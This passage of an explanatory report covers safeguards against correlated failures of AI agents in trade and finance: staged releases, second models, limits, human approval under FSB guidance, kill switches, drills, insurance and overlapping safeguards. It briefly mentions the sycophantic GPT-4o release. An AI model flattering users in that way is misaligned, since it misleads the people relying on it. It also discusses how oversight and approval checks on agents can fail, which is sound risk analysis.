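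After a faulty update crashed computers in 2024, CrowdStrike said it would release updates of that type in stages. Even a very small first group would have revealed the fault. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have been harder to catch this way, because the users who tried it before its release liked it. Staged release works only if the provider measures what has gone wrong. It also can't reveal a fault that appears only in unusual conditions unless those conditions occur during the release. If a serious shortage occurs in one week of the year, a four-week release has about an 8% chance of including it.

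The FSB draft warns that returning some AI systems to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. It adds that suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A firm might then not connect the change with its agent's strange orders. A firm can also change how its own agent behaves. The final guidance, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), notes that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. A wholesaler that connects its agent to a new payment service should therefore start with a few small orders.

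Slow releases conflict with security, however. Breeden warned that attackers can study a patch to discover the weakness it fixes, so customers who receive it last are exposed until it arrives. Providers could release security fixes quickly and changes in behaviour slowly, but a single update may contain both.

### Adding a second provider

A model from a second provider is a good replacement when the first provider's servers fail, but it is less useful for checking the first model's decisions, because both models may make the same mistake.

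Suppose the first model gets 2% of orders wrong. The wholesaler places an order only if a second model, equally accurate on average, proposes the same one. If their errors were independent, the second model would be wrong in 2% of the cases that the first got wrong, and might choose the same wrong order a third of the time. The share of bad orders that got through would be

0.02 × 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 0.013%

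But an order that confuses one model is more likely to confuse the other. If the second model is wrong in half of those cases and then makes the same mistake 60% of the time, the share is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6%

Kim and colleagues measured the 60% on one leaderboard, and the half is an invented figure. Under these assumptions, the second model stops 70% of the errors instead of more than 99%. The wholesaler also has to pay for two models and settle every disagreement between them.

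*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, but that most application developers already have a backup ready with another provider in case of an outage. The backups might still fail in a large outage. If three providers had equal shares of the market and one went down, each of the others would suddenly face 50% more demand. The paper recommends common protocols to spread this demand, since each developer now arranges its own rerouting.

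A second provider does nothing about risk rules that all the agents share, as Kohli's simulation of household savings showed.

### Limits, delays and approvals

Other measures are meant to stop an agent's mistakes from reaching other firms. If the wholesaler's software blocks any order above 300 cases, the mistaken order for 1,200 never reaches the supplier. The software has to enforce the limit, though. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares accumulated, but according to the SEC's order it had not linked that account to automatic controls on its total exposure.

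Spending limits do little harm in ordinary weeks, and one reduced costs in the supply-chain experiments by Long and colleagues. They do more harm in a crisis. When the price of oil doubles, the same limit buys half as much oil, and a manager who raises the limit to keep the shelves full also allows larger mistakes.

A delay gives people time to cancel a bad order before it becomes final. This matters because, as Nagaraj and Lee argue, monitoring can't undo irreversible harm. If somebody has a 5% chance of noticing a mistake in any given hour, holding the order for 24 hours gives a 71% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95²⁴), and holding it for 48 hours gives about 91%. The delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the orders. In a shortage, a wholesaler that waits may also lose the oil to a faster customer.

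Human approval is central to the new guidance for banks. The draft called for approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size (TechCentral, 2026). The final version of 15 October 2026 strengthened the advice on agents. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The final version also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans.

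The guidance is not binding. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft practices as an international standard and did not write them to address the risks of the most advanced models.

Triggers for human approval should work better when they are based on risk rather than size alone, because a small payment to an unknown firm can be riskier than a large one to a long-time supplier. But both kinds of trigger can miss orders that may look harmless to each firm but add up to a large total. If 100 wholesalers' agents each place an extra order for $9,000, just below a $10,000 threshold, suppliers receive $900,000 in extra orders that no person has approved.

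Approval also takes up people's attention, and Breeden thinks it unrealistic to have a person in the loop for everything agents do. People can save attention by approving rules instead of individual actions. The FSB draft describes a large bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, which analysts review before the bank uses them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% compared with the same half of the previous year. This is evidence that an agent can still be useful when people review its work. A count of the bad rules that the analysts rejected would be better evidence that the review itself works.

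The draft also recommends checking whether reviewers are effective. The wholesaler could do this by adding a few deliberately wrong orders to the manager's queue and counting how many she approves.

### Halting a whole market

A firm can switch off its own agent, but its competitors' agents will keep trading. In June 2026 Breeden asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question to explore through simulations and did not propose a rule.

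Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers that respond to prices. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, stop again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They stopped four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

The main objection is that a halt can cause the selling it is supposed to prevent. Suppose an investor has to sell shares today. If trading stops before she sells, she expects to lose $5 a share, and if it doesn't, she expects to gain $1 by waiting. With *h* as the chance of a halt, waiting pays only if

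5*h* < 1 − *h*

which means that *h* must be below one in six. Each sale moves the price closer to the trigger and raises *h*, so more investors decide to sell at once. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, set out the theory behind this rush in 1994.

China seems to have had such a rush in January 2016. Under its new rules, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 7 January, prices fell another two percentage points within about two minutes of the pause ending, which closed the market less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators suspended the rules that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell, including worries about the economy and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so nobody can say how much of the fall the rules caused.

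Halts can also hide information that traders need. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times. Traders had trouble working out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading.

Better design can reduce these problems. Triggers can be spaced more widely than China's two, which were only two percentage points apart. The American ones are at least six apart. Shorter halts also give investors less reason to rush. If being locked out cost the investor $1 a share instead of $5, waiting would be the better choice until the chance of a halt reached one half. Slowing trade may also work better than stopping it, and the FSB draft includes a gradual handover from automated to human operation as one form of kill switch.

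A halt for faulty AI would still be harder to run than one based on prices. Someone would have to decide within minutes that AI was to blame, and know which orders came from it. If the exchange blocked every AI agent, it would also block those whose buying was holding prices up. AI agents could probably make the investor's calculation faster than people, and agents running on the same model might all decide to sell in the same second.

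Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers for networks of agents outside financial markets, which would slow down or isolate groups of agents that behave abnormally. They say that today's defences, such as limits on how many requests an agent can send, mostly manage the load on a single organisation and would not contain harmful behaviour across a network.

### Drills and separate backups

If a failure spreads anyway, people have to keep things running while others repair it, and they need practice to stay able to do so. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their skills.

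The wholesaler can hold less stock if its staff practise ordering by hand. To last equally long without its agent, it needs six days of stock if staff can place 60% of the orders by hand, but 12 days if they can place only 20%. Switching the agent off for one day every three months so that staff can practise is probably cheaper than storing twice as much perishable food.

If one firm practises working by hand on an ordinary day, the drill is only a partial test, because its suppliers' agents still answer. A joint drill, with buyers, suppliers and the bank all working by hand, would reveal more but be much harder to organise. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than they have so far, and to improve their tools for testing for it.

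She also asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate systems to switch to, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines. One institution could also take over another's basic functions, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, which began in 2022.

It is hard to keep a backup both separate and current. A backup that receives every update also receives the faulty one, but without updates its prices and stock records will be out of date when staff need them. The wholesaler could copy its data to the backup every day but keep the backup's software one version behind, provided the older version can still read the data.

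### Supervising the suppliers

Although a bank can drill its staff, it can't inspect most of the technology its agents run on. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The suppliers may all be unaware of such a risk, and it may not appear until the bank uses the finished system. Reed and colleagues also argue that supervision after the event does little to manage the risks of autonomous AI. Britain and the European Union have each given financial authorities direct powers over critical suppliers.

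The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to finance, inspect them, make recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, but the authorities may be able to examine some AI services through the cloud companies that sell them.

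Britain's rules for critical third parties also took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates. A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had designated none, and urged it to designate critical AI and cloud providers.

Even full use of these powers would leave much of the problem unsolved. Lawmakers wrote them mainly with outages and cyberattacks in mind. A supervisor can confirm that a provider's data centres would survive a fire without learning how its model will act in a drought. Both regimes also cover only suppliers to the financial sector, so neither protects a food wholesaler whose agent comes from a company that banks don't use.

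### Insuring losses that strike together

Insurance could keep the wholesaler solvent while it recovers, but insurers have trouble with losses that hit many clients at once.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with an independent 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It pays out $10 million in an average year and about $18 million in the worst year in a hundred. Now suppose that 600 of the clients depend on one AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a defect that would cost 300 of them $1 million each. The defect adds only $3 million to the average yearly cost, but the insurer needs $300 million on hand in case it happens. If holding that money costs 8% a year, that adds another $24 million. The average cost of insuring a client rises from about $10,000 to about $37,000.

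Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one event causes losses for many clients at once. To measure it, they record which suppliers each client depends on and imagine an event such as a defective model update. They add up what they would owe to every client it hit and estimate how often losses that large would occur. Trout and colleagues want insurers to calculate the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years, as they do for cyberattacks. Insurers would need to know how many agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools, which Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks systematically. The insurance contract has to specify whether a thousand losses from one update count as one event or a thousand, because its payout limits may apply to each event.

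For now, insurers mostly avoid the risk by excluding events such as a large outage at a model provider and limiting their cover to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think that limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and would profit from that growth.

Insurers might also withdraw coverage when firms need it most. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers reacted the same way. They suggest that governments guarantee the largest losses, which could keep firms such as the wholesaler in business.

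### Safeguards that share a weakness

Since every measure can fail, a firm will probably want several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit of having several depends heavily on whether they fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail at once in one of every 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and the other nine add no protection to the first.

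Real safeguards are likely to fall between these extremes. Suppose the wholesaler has a detector, a spending limit and a manager who approves unusual orders, and each fails 10% of the time on average. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. But suppose there is a shortage 5% of the time, and each safeguard fails 90% of the time during shortages. The strange prices make the detector unreliable, someone has raised the limit and the manager is overloaded. At other times each fails about 6% of the time, which keeps the average at 10%. All three would then fail together about 3.7% of the time, almost always during a shortage.

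A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to 3.3%. One that failed 30% of the time, whether or not there was a shortage, would reduce it to 1.1%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that, in research, a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest is often worth more than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three methods that take the fewest resources to apply train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, and almost all the same conditions could defeat them. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model applied what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. The exception, a proposed system that would explain and answer questions but not act, would probably be much less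 capable than current models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai call these theoretical judgements exploratory, and their comparison covers methods of building AI systems, not monitoring or economic safeguards.

Their reasoning still suggests that firms should want some protection that doesn't depend on how a model behaves, such as extra stock, a fixed delay on large payments, or staff who can order by telephone. Each of these may add more safety than a second model that checks the first. They could still fail together, because a long enough shortage would empty the warehouse, push managers to waive the delay, and leave staff unable to find a supplier with stock.
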